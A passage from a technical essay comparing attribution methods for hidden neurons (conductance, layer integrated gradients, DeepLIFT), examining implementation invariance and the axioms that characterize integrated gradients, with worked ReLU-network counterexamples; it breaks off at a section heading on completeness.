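Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that their path form of conductance inherits implementation invariance from IG, but they do not define the property for hidden neurons. The claim is true if the property means that the same G and H give the same scores, but Ramakrishnan's pair is a counterexample if it means that the same F gives the same scores. Their argument supports the claim only in the first sense. They observe that the "input" of a path method can also be a hidden layer. G is then the function to be explained, and IG's invariance covers different ways of implementing G.

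Dhamdhere and colleagues were more cautious. Their list of properties for conductance leaves out implementation invariance, and they say they have no theorem showing that their definition is the best one. Lundstrom and colleagues define an attribution method as a function of the input, the baseline and F, so it cannot also depend on a choice of hidden layer. They mention in a footnote that the definition could be widened to include the implementation. Scores for hidden neurons need a wider definition of this kind.

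### A cancelling pair of neurons

A small change to the example network shows how much freedom the implementation leaves. Add two more hidden neurons, h3 and h4, that both compute ReLU(x1), and connect them to the outer unit with weights k and −k:

F = ReLU(h1 + h2 + k·h3 − k·h4 − 1).

The two additions cancel for every input, so F is the same function as before. The outer unit is still active over the last third of the path, where h3 and h4 both rise at speed 1. The conductances of the four neurons are therefore

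(1/3, 2/3, k/3, −k/3).

The scores sum to 1, but k can be any number. With k = 30, the copies receive 10 and −10, although the output rises by only 1. When k exceeds 2, both copies rank above h1 and h2 by absolute score. Layer integrated gradients has the same problem and gives the copies k/2 and −k/2.

This doesn't violate the restated axiom, since the new network has a different G and a different H. The scores also reflect each neuron's individual effect on the output. If h3 alone returns to zero, the output at (1, 1) becomes ReLU(1 − k), which is 0 for k ≥ 1. If h4 alone returns to zero, the output rises to 1 + k. If both return to zero, the output doesn't change.

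Adding up the scores of exact copies removes the ambiguity. Here h1, h3 and h4 always have the same activation, and their conductances sum to 1/3, the score of h1 in the original network. In general, the conductances of identical neurons sum to the conductance of a single neuron that replaces them all. This is because their activations change at the same rate along the path, so the rate factors out of the sum, and their partial derivatives sum to the derivative with respect to the single neuron. Adding scores does not resolve the ambiguity in Ramakrishnan's pair, where no two neurons are identical.

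### Duplicate neurons and activations that no input produces

The networks in the next example have the same hidden layer and the same output. A single input x, which goes from 0 to 1, feeds two neurons, h1 = h2 = x. Each of the following choices of G gives F(x) = x.

| G(h1, h2) | ∂G/∂h1 | ∂G/∂h2 | Conductances |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (h1 + h2)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) |
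| (1 + c)·h1 − c·h2 | 1 + c | −c | (1 + c, −c) |

In the last row, c can be any number, so any pair of scores that sums to 1 is possible. F and H together do not determine the conductances, so the restated axiom has to include G.

Every input produces activations with h1 = h2, where all these versions of G agree. But their partial derivatives can differ, because ∂G/∂h1 measures how the output changes when h1 changes and h2 stays fixed, which no change to the input can cause. This weakens the case for conductance's bent path over the straight path of layer integrated gradients. The bent path contains only activations that inputs can produce, but the gradient there can depend on nearby activations that no input produces.

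The original example network avoids this problem because its two inputs control h1 and h2 independently. Every pair of activations between 0 and 1 comes from some input, so F and H determine G on that whole square. When a layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, the activations it can produce have zero volume in the space of all activations, so F does not fully determine the gradient of G.

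### Rescaling a neuron and rotating a layer

A network's conductances don't change when a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number λ and its outgoing weights are divided by λ. The neuron's activation and its speed become λ times as large, and ∂G/∂hⱼ becomes 1/λ times as large, so the product of the speed and ∂G/∂hⱼ stays the same. In the example network with λ = 10, h1 becomes ReLU(10·x1) with an outgoing weight of 0.1. Its conductance is still 0.1 × 10 × 1/3 = 1/3, but its activation at the input rises from 1 to 10 and its internal influence falls from 1/3 to 1/30. Activation and internal influence therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Lundstrom and colleagues discuss the corresponding property for inputs, affine scale invariance, under which changing a feature's unit or zero point doesn't alter the scores.

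Reordering the neurons reorders their scores in the same way. If a network is identifiable in the sense of Grillo and Montúfar, these are the only changes that preserve F, so every network of the same architecture that computes F has the same conductances up to the order of the neurons. The original axiom therefore holds in this restricted setting, which excludes the cancelling pair because that construction adds neurons.

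Mixing neurons is different. Rotate the hidden layer of the example network by 45 degrees, so that the new units are

u = (h1 + h2)/√2 and v = (h2 − h1)/√2.

Since h1 + h2 = √2·u, the second half of the network becomes ReLU(√2·u − 1), which no longer depends on v. Over the last third of the path, u increases at a rate of 3/√2. The conductance of u is therefore √2 × 3/√2 × 1/3 = 1, and the conductance of v is 0. Before the rotation, the two conductances were 1/3 and 2/3.

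The sum stays at 1, and would for any invertible matrix R in place of the rotation. The new activations R·h move with velocity R·h′, and the gradient with respect to them is (R⁻¹)ᵀ∇G. The dot product of this gradient and the velocity is ∇G · R⁻¹R·h′ = ∇G · h′, the same as before. R cancels in this total but not in the individual terms, which are the scores of single neurons.

A ReLU layer limits where the rotation can go. Because v can be negative, it can't be the output of a ReLU, so the rotation has to sit between the ReLUs and the next set of weights. The original neurons are therefore special in that the network applies its nonlinearity to each of them separately. Conductance can't be used to determine whether they are also the best units for an explanation.

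### Axioms for a network cut at a layer

Leino and colleagues wrote axioms for exactly this setting in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They call a cut f = g∘h a slice, and their measure is internal influence, averaged over a distribution P of inputs. They begin with three axioms for inputs:

- **Linear agreement.** In a linear model, the influence of an input is its coefficient.
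- **Distributional marginality.** If two functions have the same partial derivative with respect to an input, with probability 1 under P, then that input has the same influence in both.
- **Distribution linearity.** The influence under a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of the separate influences.

The average partial derivative is the only measure that satisfies linear agreement, marginality and distribution linearity. The proof starts from a distribution concentrated at one point, a, where f has the same partial derivative with respect to xᵢ as a linear function whose coefficient is ∂f/∂xᵢ(a). Marginality implies that xᵢ has the same influence on both functions, and linear agreement implies that this influence equals the coefficient. Distribution linearity then extends the result from single points to any distribution P.

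Two more axioms cover hidden neurons. Slice invariance requires neuron j to have the same influence in two slices that meet two conditions. Neuron j must compute the same function of the input in both slices, and, for every input, the output must respond to changes in neuron j in the same way in both slices when the rest of the layer is held at the values that input produces. The preprocessing axiom applies when the other inputs perfectly predict one input. If a neuron computes that prediction and replaces the input, it must have the same influence the input had.

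Slice invariance is an implementation invariance for a single neuron. It is stronger than the version that fixes G and H because it lets the rest of the layer change. In the example network, h1 can share its layer with h2, with h2 and the cancelling pair, or with the raw input x2 (in which case the ReLU that computes h2 becomes part of G), and its conductance is 1/3 in all three cases. Conductance satisfies the axiom in general because the conditions fix both the neuron's activation along the path and ∂G/∂hⱼ at the layer activations the path produces.

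Layer integrated gradients violates implementation invariance because the score of h1 depends on whether the layer is cut before or after another neuron's ReLU. When h1 shares its layer with h2, its score is 1/2. When h1 shares the layer with x2, both units follow the straight line (s, s), and the outer unit is on only when s + (2s − 1) > 1. This is the last third of the path, so h1 scores 1/3. This dependence is a better reason to prefer conductance than the claim that conductance stays among reachable activations.

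Leino and colleagues state that internal influence is the only measure that satisfies slice invariance and preprocessing, but this holds only if their earlier result about which input measure to use is also assumed. The preprocessing axiom equates a neuron's score with an input's score, so it depends on how inputs are scored. If they are scored with IG, conductance satisfies both axioms. A neuron that reproduces an input along the whole path changes at the same rate as that input and has the same gradient, so its conductance equals the input's IG score.

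Linear agreement is the axiom that rules out conductance. In a linear model, IG gives the coefficient times the change in the feature, whereas the axiom requires the coefficient alone. The uniqueness theorem therefore depends on first choosing to measure sensitivity rather than shares of a change. Leino and colleagues defend that choice. They see no reason to require completeness of a measure of influence, and they note that some power indices in cooperative game theory also lack it. They suspect that the two kinds of measure have complementary uses.

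### Why DeepLIFT fails even for inputs

DeepLIFT compares each unit's value at the baseline with its value at the input. Its Rescale rule assigns each ReLU a multiplier, which is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. The method then multiplies these ratios and the weights backward through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues tested it on the two equivalent networks from the discussion of implementation invariance for inputs, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1).

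| | ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) | ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of the ReLU on x1 | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
| Multiplier of the ReLU on x2 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the outer unit's input | from −1 to 1 | from 0 to 1 |
| Multiplier of the outer unit | 1/2 | 1 |
| Score of x1 | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 3/2 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Score of x2 | −1 × 1 × 1/2 = −1/2 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |

Both pairs of scores sum to 1, the change in output, but they divide it differently because the constant −1 is in a different position in each network. In the first network it enters the outer unit, whose multiplier halves both scores. In the second it enters the ReLU on x1 and reduces only x1's score. IG gives (3/2, −1/2) for both networks.

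Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule does not hold for finite differences. But the inequality they print is an equality, because the intermediate differences cancel, so finite differences multiply correctly along a single chain of units. The failure requires a unit with several inputs, as here. The unit's multiplier describes the effect of all its inputs changing together, but DeepLIFT applies it to each input separately.

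Shrikumar and colleagues concede that DeepLIFT could give "slightly different results" for equivalent networks, but in this example the score of x2 doubles. If x1 and x2 are the activations of a hidden layer, the two networks implement the same G in different ways, so DeepLIFT also fails the restated axiom.

### A defect or the purpose

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that dependence on the implementation is a defect. Attributing an output to input features means assigning them blame or credit, a task defined without reference to the network's internals, so the result should not depend on which of several equivalent networks training happens to produce. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends IG to interactions between features, adds that without the axiom the scores may encode unimportant details of model structure instead of the decision surface. It raises this objection to a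 method that finds interactions by examining a network's first layer, since equivalent networks can have very different first layers.

This argument is convincing for input features, but hidden neurons raise a different question. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how networks compute their outputs, aims to explain how a model transforms and combines information across its layers. Equal scores for Ramakrishnan's two networks could not serve that aim, because along the path every neuron is off in one network, while in the other every neuron is on until the very end. Dhamdhere and colleagues accept that their scores depend on the implementation. They rely on the network's own abstractions, the filters in its hidden layers, instead of human-defined concepts, and they admit that this may make the explanations less intuitive.

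This second reading suits neuron scores better, but it only justifies letting the scores depend on G and H. Two programs that compute the same G and the same H carry out the same steps at the level of the chosen layer, so it is still a defect that DeepLIFT gives them different scores. A researcher who finds different neuron scores in two separately trained networks cannot conclude that the networks learned different functions. A score of 10 for a copy of ReLU(x1) comes from the weights k and −k and does not measure how much the task depends on x1.

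The second reading also tends to assume that a network has only one mechanism to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this on networks that had learned Boolean functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. It found several in every case. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed more than one interpretation. Several algorithms matched the network's causal structure, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of the same network. Conductance avoids some of this ambiguity because it takes the neurons as given, but the rotation example shows how much its attributions depend on that choice.

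The paper mentions a pragmatic alternative, under which an explanation need only predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it. The conductances of the cancelling pair partly meet this standard. With k = 1, they are 1/3 for h3 and −1/3 for h4. Returning h3 to zero lowers the output by 1, and returning h4 to zero raises it by 1, so both conductances have the right sign but a third of the right size.

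## Which hidden-layer method the axioms single out

Conductance gives the hidden neurons of the example network scores of 1/3 and 2/3, while layer integrated gradients gives each of them 1/2. Both methods satisfy completeness, linearity and the restated form of implementation invariance, so we need further axioms to choose between them. For input features, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that the axioms leave only IG. Their argument has gaps, which later authors closed by adding axioms. The resulting theorems also apply to a hidden layer if we treat G as the function and the neurons as its inputs.

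### Friedman's theorem and the 2017 claim

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed first that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and then that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They gave no proof of the first claim and relied instead on Friedman's theorem about cost sharing.

Lundstrom and colleagues restate the theorem for a cost F(x) that depends on the agents' demands x. A method of dividing the cost satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy if and only if it is a weighted average of path methods with monotone paths, meaning paths along which no coordinate reverses direction. The weights can depend on the demands but not on F.

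The theorem has assumptions that suit costs but not neural networks. In a talk about their paper, Lundstrom and colleagues set out the differences:

| | Friedman's cost sharing | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Never falls when a demand rises | Can rise or fall |
| Smoothness | Continuous first derivatives | Continuous, but can have kinks |
| Baseline | Zero | Any possible input |
| Scores | Never negative | Any real number |

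The last row leads to a counterexample with F = x1·x2, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path runs in straight segments from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0). On the first segment, x2 rises, but the slope of F in x2 is x1, which is 0, so this adds nothing to the score of x2. On the second, x1 rises from 0 to 1 while x2 is 1, which adds 1 to the score of x1. On the third, x2 falls from 1 to 0 while x1 is 1, which adds −1 to the score of x2, so the final scores are (1, −1).

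Like every path method, this method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, but it is not an average of monotone path methods. F has no negative slopes on the unit square, and a monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) never lowers a coordinate. Every product of slope and movement is therefore at least zero, and no average of such paths can produce a score of −1. This makes the 2017 claim false if "path methods" means methods with monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues read it that way because Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths.

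If paths may take detours, the four axioms hardly limit the scores. For F = x1·x2 and the input (1, 1), IG gives (1/2, 1/2). If the path first goes clockwise around the unit square n times, each circuit adds (1, −1), so the scores become (1/2 + n, 1/2 − n).

Affine scale invariance, the axiom about units and zero points, does not single out a method either. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy it together with dummy, linearity and completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample that uses a path that circles the square once and then follows the diagonal. For F = x1·x2², the attributions are (−2/3, 5/3), so x1 gets a negative attribution even though both features increase and F increases with each of them.

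### Non-decreasing positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity (NDP). It requires that no feature receive a negative score if F never decreases along any monotone path from baseline to input. NDP corresponds to Friedman's rule that nobody pays a negative share. For functions with continuous first derivatives, they prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods.

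One direction follows from the argument about signs above. The other direction reduces the problem to Friedman's:

1. Shift the coordinates so that the baseline is zero, and flip any coordinate that falls, so that every feature moves upward.
2. On a closed box the slopes of F have a lower bound, so there are constants cᵢ for which F(y) + Σᵢ cᵢyᵢ has no negative slope. For example, F = −x1·x2 has slopes of −x2 and −x1, which are never below −1 on the unit square, so −x1·x2 + x1 + x2 never falls there.
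3. By NDP, the method gives this new function no negative scores. Friedman's theorem now applies, and the scores are an average over monotone paths.
4. Subtract the linear function again. Dummy and completeness force the score of feature i for Σᵢ cᵢyᵢ to be cᵢxᵢ, and every path from 0 to x gives the same amount. The linear terms cancel, which leaves an average over monotone paths for F itself.

The proof also needs the scores to depend only on the values of F inside the box whose opposite corners are the baseline and the input, which NDP guarantees. If two functions agree inside the box, their difference is zero there, so neither the difference nor its negative decreases. NDP then requires the scores of both to be at least zero. By linearity, one set of scores is the negative of the other, so all of them are zero and the two functions have the same scores. In the counterexample, the box between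 (0, 0) and (1, 0) is a line segment on which F is zero, and the scores of 1 and −1 come entirely from points outside it.

The theorem gives an average over paths because any weighted average of two methods that satisfy all four axioms also satisfies them. For F = x1·x2 and the input (1, 1), moving x1 first gives the attributions (0, 1), moving x2 first gives (1, 0), and weighted averages of the two give every split in between. In this example, NDP restricts each share to between 0 and 1 but does not determine its value.

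No one yet knows what the original four axioms imply without NDP. Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture that only averages over paths of bounded length, monotone or not, satisfy these axioms, but they have not ruled out other kinds of methods.

### Axioms that select the straight line

The second step of the 2017 argument used symmetry to pick one path. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, objected that symmetry constrains a path only when two features share both a baseline value and an input value. A method can follow the straight line in those cases and bend in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an explicit example on the unit square:

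γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

When both features move the same distance, they have the same exponent and the path is straight. Otherwise it curves. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1/2), the path is (t, ½·t^(1/4)), and for F = x1·x2 it gives attributions of (0.4, 0.1), whereas IG gives (0.25, 0.25). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger symmetry axiom, which compares an input with its mirror image when the two features have different values. Other paths also satisfy it if they bend in mirrored ways.

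They then prove several characterizations that do single out IG. Some cover only analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point.

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All methods that compare an input with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, NDP, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
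| The same, for analytic functions | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| The same, for analytic functions | A fixed rule for monomials, continuity of Taylor approximations |

The characterization in the first row assumes a path method. Affine scale invariance requires that, for every input whose features all differ from the baseline, the path is a stretched copy of one path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1). All features have equal endpoints on that path, so symmetry applies to every pair. If two coordinates γᵢ and γⱼ ever differ, there is an interval where one of them, say γᵢ, is larger and at whose ends they are equal. A symmetric function that equals xᵢ·xⱼ during that interval and is constant before and after gives feature i a score of ∫γⱼ dγᵢ and feature j a score of ∫γᵢ dγⱼ. Since γᵢ is larger, j gets the higher score, which violates symmetry. All coordinates must therefore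 move together, and stretching the path back gives the straight line from the baseline to any input.

Proportionality, in the second row, applies to functions that depend only on the sum of their inputs. It requires each feature's score to be proportional to the feature's value when the baseline is zero. The axiom comes from settings where several people invest together and divide the return, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems more sensible there than in machine learning. It has a natural interpretation in a hidden layer, though, because a unit in the next layer depends only on a weighted sum of the neurons below it. Combined with affine scale invariance, the axiom requires each neuron's share of that unit's change to be proportional to the neuron's weight times its change in activation.

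Symmetric monotonicity adapts an idea that Young introduced in economics in 1985. It compares features by their score per unit, which is the score divided by the distance the feature moved. If one function's slope in feature i never exceeds another function's slope in feature j, then the score per unit of i must not exceed the score per unit of j. A feature that does not move receives zero. The approach does not assume a path, and it does not assume NDP when the functions are analytic.

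The last row starts from monomials. For F = x1¹⁰⁰·x2 with a zero baseline and the input (2, 2), the output is 2¹⁰¹. Shapley–Shubik divides this equally between x1 and x2. IG gives x1 a share of 100/101, because 100 of the 101 factors are x1. In general, IG divides a monomial's output in proportion to its exponents. If the scores of a function's Taylor polynomials must also converge to the scores of the function itself, this rule determines the scores of every analytic function.

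Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the symmetric monotonicity characterization of integrated gradients (IG) to ReLU networks for which IG's integral exists. They do this either by adding non-decreasing positivity (NDP) or by replacing slopes with finite differences. The characterizations by symmetry and by proportionality cover these networks without either change.

In their textbook account, Sarpong and Commey still present IG as the only method that satisfies the 2017 axioms, including symmetry preservation. Shapley–Shubik and the curved path above also satisfy all of those axioms. Sarpong and Commey also write that each characterization fixes the path in advance, but this is true only of the result for path methods. The others derive the straight line from axioms that do not mention a path.

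### Conductance under the same axioms

Layer integrated gradients is IG applied to G, so it inherits these properties relative to G. The theorems rule out every other method whose scores depend only on G and the layer's activations at the two endpoints. Conductance is outside this class because it also depends on the curve h(t) between those activations.

In the example network this curve is monotone, since neither neuron's activation ever falls. Conductance is then a monotone path method for G, and it satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP. But it violates symmetry, because swapping h1 and h2 does not change G = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) and both activations rise from 0 to 1, yet the scores are 1/3 and 2/3. These scores also violate proportionality, because G depends only on the sum of the activations, and the finite-difference form of symmetric monotonicity, because G responds equally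 to both neurons everywhere.

NDP can fail as well, but only if an activation reverses direction. Let a single input x run from 0 to 3, and define

h1 = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2),

h2 = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3),

with the same G as before.

| Stretch of the path | h1 | h2 | G | Added to h1's score | Added to h2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < x < 1 | 0 | rises to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
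| 1 < x < 2 | rises to 1 | 1 | rises to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 < x < 3 | 1 | falls to 0 | falls to 0 | 0 | −1 |

The activations follow the same path around the square as in Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample, and the conductances are (1, −1). G never falls when a neuron's activation rises, so NDP requires both scores to be at least zero. Conductance violates this by giving h2 a score of −1, even though h2's activation starts and ends at 0. Layer integrated gradients follows the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where G stays at zero, so it gives (0, 0).

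A detour of this kind can also break Sensitivity(a). If h1 and h2 stay the same but G = ReLU(h1 − h2), the output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 3, and h1 is the only neuron whose activation differs at the two ends. But the output stays at zero until x = 2 and then rises because h2 falls, so conductance attributes 0 to h1 and 1 to h2. Lundstrom and colleagues note that completeness implies Sensitivity(a) for monotone path methods but not for path methods in general, and the path here is not monotone.

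The table lists the two methods' scores. The row for G = h1·h2 uses the example network's activations and tests the rule for monomials.

| Axiom | G | Activations | Layer integrated gradients | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) | Example network | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| Rule for monomials | h1·h2 | Example network | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 3/4) |
| NDP | ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) | Detour | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
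| Sensitivity(a) | ReLU(h1 − h2) | Detour | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The failures of NDP and Sensitivity(a) cannot occur in the first hidden layer of a ReLU network. Each neuron there applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs, which changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so the activation never reverses. Activations can reverse in deeper layers, and the detour needs a second layer because h1 and h2 are themselves combinations of ReLUs. A user can check for reversals using the activations already computed at each step of the usual sum for conductance. If no activation in the layer reverses, conductance satisfies both axioms for that baseline and input.

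Whether a score like −1 for h2 is an error depends on what the scores are for. The score is misleading as a measure of what h2 contributes to the output at x = 3, because h2 is already at its baseline activation there and returning it to baseline changes nothing. But it correctly describes the route from baseline to input, along which the fall of h2 cancelled the increase that h1 had produced. The axioms relative to G favour comparing endpoints because they do not depend on the route.

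Symmetry can be adapted to take the whole input line into account. Suppose that two neurons play the same role in G and have equal activations at every point of the line, not only at its ends. Their activations then change at the same rate, and G has the same slope with respect to each, so their conductances are equal. The neurons in the example network do not meet this condition, because h2 stays off until halfway along the line. The usual argument for symmetry, that nothing distinguishes the two features, therefore does not apply to them.

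### Symmetry or agreement with the input scores

Layer integrated gradients satisfies the axioms relative to G, but its scores can contradict the inputs' IG scores. In the example network, x1 affects the output only through h1, and h1 depends only on x1. IG gives x1 a score of 1/3. If a hidden layer passes on the inputs' credit, h1 must also receive 1/3, but layer integrated gradients gives it 1/2. The mismatch is reversed for the second input and neuron, where x2 receives 2/3 and h2 receives 1/2.

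Conductance avoids this because the inputs' scores and the neurons' scores are the row and column totals of the same table of flows. No such table exists for layer integrated gradients here. Since h1 responds only to x1 and h2 only to x2, the entries for x1 through h2 and for x2 through h1 would have to be zero. The two remaining entries would then have to be 1/3 and 2/3 to match the inputs' scores, but 1/2 and 1/2 to match the neurons' scores.

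No method, including these two, can satisfy completeness and symmetry relative to G and also always match neuron scores to input scores. Matching here means that a neuron gets the IG score of an input when that input feeds only that neuron and the neuron receives no other input. In the example network, completeness and symmetry require neuron scores of (1/2, 1/2), while matching the input scores requires (1/3, 2/3).

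NDP conflicts with the input scores in the same way. Suppose the detour network has two inputs, with h1 depending only on x1 and h2 only on x2, and both inputs move together from 0 to 3. IG then gives the inputs scores of (1, −1). These scores do not violate NDP for the inputs, because F falls when x2 moves from 2 to 3. But a method that agrees with them must give h2 a score of −1, which NDP relative to G forbids.

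Agreement with the input scores does not by itself establish conductance as the only alternative, although it does determine the neurons' scores when each neuron has its own input. When neurons share inputs, moving an amount from one entry to another in the same row of the table keeps the row total but changes the neurons' scores. Conductance uses the chain rule to fix the entries. Dhamdhere and colleagues do not claim that this choice is unique, and the theorems for IG do not establish that it is, because they concern a function and two endpoints.

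Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do not expect a single best method even for inputs. They note that economists have proved that no cost-sharing rule has every desirable property, and they suggest using the less common axioms to decide where IG is suitable. For a hidden layer, the choice depends on whether one treats the layer as the start of the computation, which favours layer integrated gradients, or as a stage through which the inputs act, which favours conductance.

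### An argument from changes of coordinates

The essay *Interpretability*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends the straight path with an axiom designed for hidden layers. It aims to attribute an activation in one layer to the activations in an earlier layer. It argues that these activations form a vector, which one can describe in any basis, and that whatever matters for the computation should not depend on the basis.

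Their axiom is consistency under coordinate transformations. If we measure the activations from the baseline and rotate the coordinates so that the first axis points along the activation vector, all other coordinates are zero at both the input and the baseline. The first coordinate should therefore receive the entire score and the others none.

In the example network the activation vector is (1, 1), and the rotated coordinates are again u = (h1 + h2)/√2 and v = (h2 − h1)/√2. Layer integrated gradients satisfies the axiom because v is zero all along the straight line. Conductance violates it when G = ReLU(2·h2 − 1). The output begins to rise at t = 3/4, and from there h1 gains 1/4 and h2 gains 1/2, so u gains 0.75/√2 and v gains 0.25/√2. The slope of G in each rotated coordinate is √2, so the conductances are 3/4 for u and 1/4 for v.

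The essay also claims that IG is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity. Its proof sketch first uses Friedman's theorem to conclude that the other four axioms allow only averages over monotone paths. It then argues that every monotone path except the straight line gives some score to a direction that should have none, and that these unwanted scores cannot cancel in the average.

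The function G = u·v² shows why they cannot. G is zero at both ends of the path, so the scores of u and v sum to zero. The score of u is ∫v² du, so the score of v is −∫v² du. On a monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), u rises whenever the path moves, so the integral is positive if the path leaves the diagonal. Every such path therefore gives v a negative score. An average of negative scores cannot be zero, so every path must be straight.

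The first step of the sketch repeats the 2017 mistake. Friedman's theorem assumes non-decreasing functions and non-negative scores, and a network's activations satisfy neither condition. The essay has no counterpart to NDP. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) relies on the same uniqueness claim to choose IG for measuring interactions between layers. Adding NDP to the axioms fixes this step for functions with continuous first derivatives, because Lundstrom and colleagues' theorem then supplies the monotone paths.

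Another repair does not need NDP but assumes that the method is a path method or an average of path methods. Under the coordinate axiom, the method's scores must then equal those of IG, even if the paths are not monotone. The argument for two neurons with activations (1, 1) is as follows.

1. The score of v is ∫ ∂G/∂v dv, and it must be zero for every smooth G. Any smooth function φ is the derivative ∂G/∂v of some G, so ∫φ dv = 0 for every φ.
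2. Let g = ∂G/∂h1. Since h1 = (u − v)/√2, the score of h1 is (∫g du − ∫g dv)/√2. The second integral is zero by step 1.
3. Let Ψ(u, v) be the integral of g from 0 to u with v held fixed. The total change in Ψ along the path is ∫g du + ∫ ∂Ψ/∂v dv, and the last term is again zero by step 1.
4. Hence ∫g du equals Ψ(√2, 0) − Ψ(0, 0), which is the integral of g along the straight line. The score of h1 is its IG score, and the same steps work for h2.

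The axiom thus directly rules out the path behind Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample, because that path gives −1 to a coordinate that is zero at both the baseline and the input. The only part of the essay's claim that remains unproved is whether completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance force an average over paths, which Lundstrom and colleagues leave open.

Scoring a rotated coordinate is also ambiguous. If one rotates the layer and then applies the method afresh in the new coordinates, every monotone path method passes the test, because v is zero at both ends and a monotone path has to keep it there. Even Shapley–Shubik passes, since only one coordinate is left to switch on. The axiom excludes these methods only if the path stays the same when the basis changes, as the essay's proof assumes. Much of the uniqueness therefore comes from requiring a path that can be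 defined without reference to individual neurons.

The argument for the axiom is that inactive coordinates cannot influence anything. v is inactive at the baseline and at the input, but between them h1 exceeds h2 and v is negative. Someone who accepts the path the activations take as part of the explanation therefore has no reason to give v a score of zero. The axiom is also less appealing in a ReLU layer, because the neurons there are not an arbitrary basis.

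Bushnaq and colleagues have a use for which it is well suited. They replace the neurons of each layer with new directions, chosen to remove parts of the activations that do not affect later layers and to make interactions between adjacent layers sparse. They then apply IG to each pair of adjacent layers, with zero as the baseline:

Aᵢⱼ = fⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ(αf) dα,

where f is the activation vector of the earlier layer and Fᵢ computes feature i of the later one. To summarize a dataset they take the root mean square of these scores, which prevents positive and negative values from cancelling but gives up completeness. On two small models, one for modular addition and one for classifying images, the new directions captured the relevant computation better than principal components did. On language models the method brought no substantial improvement. These experiments test the choice of directions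 and do not compare IG with conductance.

*Interpretability* acknowledges that the choice of baseline is a weak point. If each layer's baseline is its average activation over a dataset, the baselines of successive layers do not match, because a layer's average output is generally not its output for the average input. The scores then do not add up from one layer to the next. Conductance avoids this problem because it computes every layer's baseline from a single baseline input. Layer integrated gradients also avoids it when it uses the layer's response to that input as the baseline.

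## When a ReLU network's path integral exists

Lundstrom and colleagues' theorem about averages over monotone paths covers functions with continuous first derivatives. This excludes ReLU networks, whose slopes jump at kinks. The missing gradient at a kink doesn't affect the integral if the path crosses the kink at a single moment. But if the path stays on the kink for a stretch of time, there may be no gradient to integrate there, and the path method then gives no score.

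### Crossing a kink and staying on one

On IG's path through the example network, the neuron h2 switches on at t = 1/2 and the outer unit at t = 2/3. F has a gradient at t = 1/2, because the outer unit is still off and F is zero all around that point. The kink in F is at t = 2/3, where ∂F/∂x1 jumps from 0 to 1 and ∂F/∂x2 from 0 to 2. Even if we set ∂F/∂x1 to 1,000,000 at t = 2/3, IG₁ would still be 1/3, because a single point has length zero and adds nothing to the integral.

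In any ReLU network, a straight path crosses ReLU switching points only finitely many times, so these crossings don't prevent the path integral from existing. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) splits the path into pieces on which every ReLU stays on the same side of its switching point, so the gradient is constant within each piece.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example of the harmful case, F = max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Every point of the path has the form (t, t). If x1 rises slightly from there, the maximum rises with it, but if x1 falls slightly, the maximum stays at t. So at every point of the path, the slope in x1 is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and the same is true of x2. The output rises from 0 to 1 along the path with slope 1, but its division between the two inputs is undefined because neither partial derivative exists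 there.

A path can also stay on a kink for part of the way. On the same line, max(x1, x2, 1/2) is constant until t = 1/2 and has no gradient after that.

### What completeness requires

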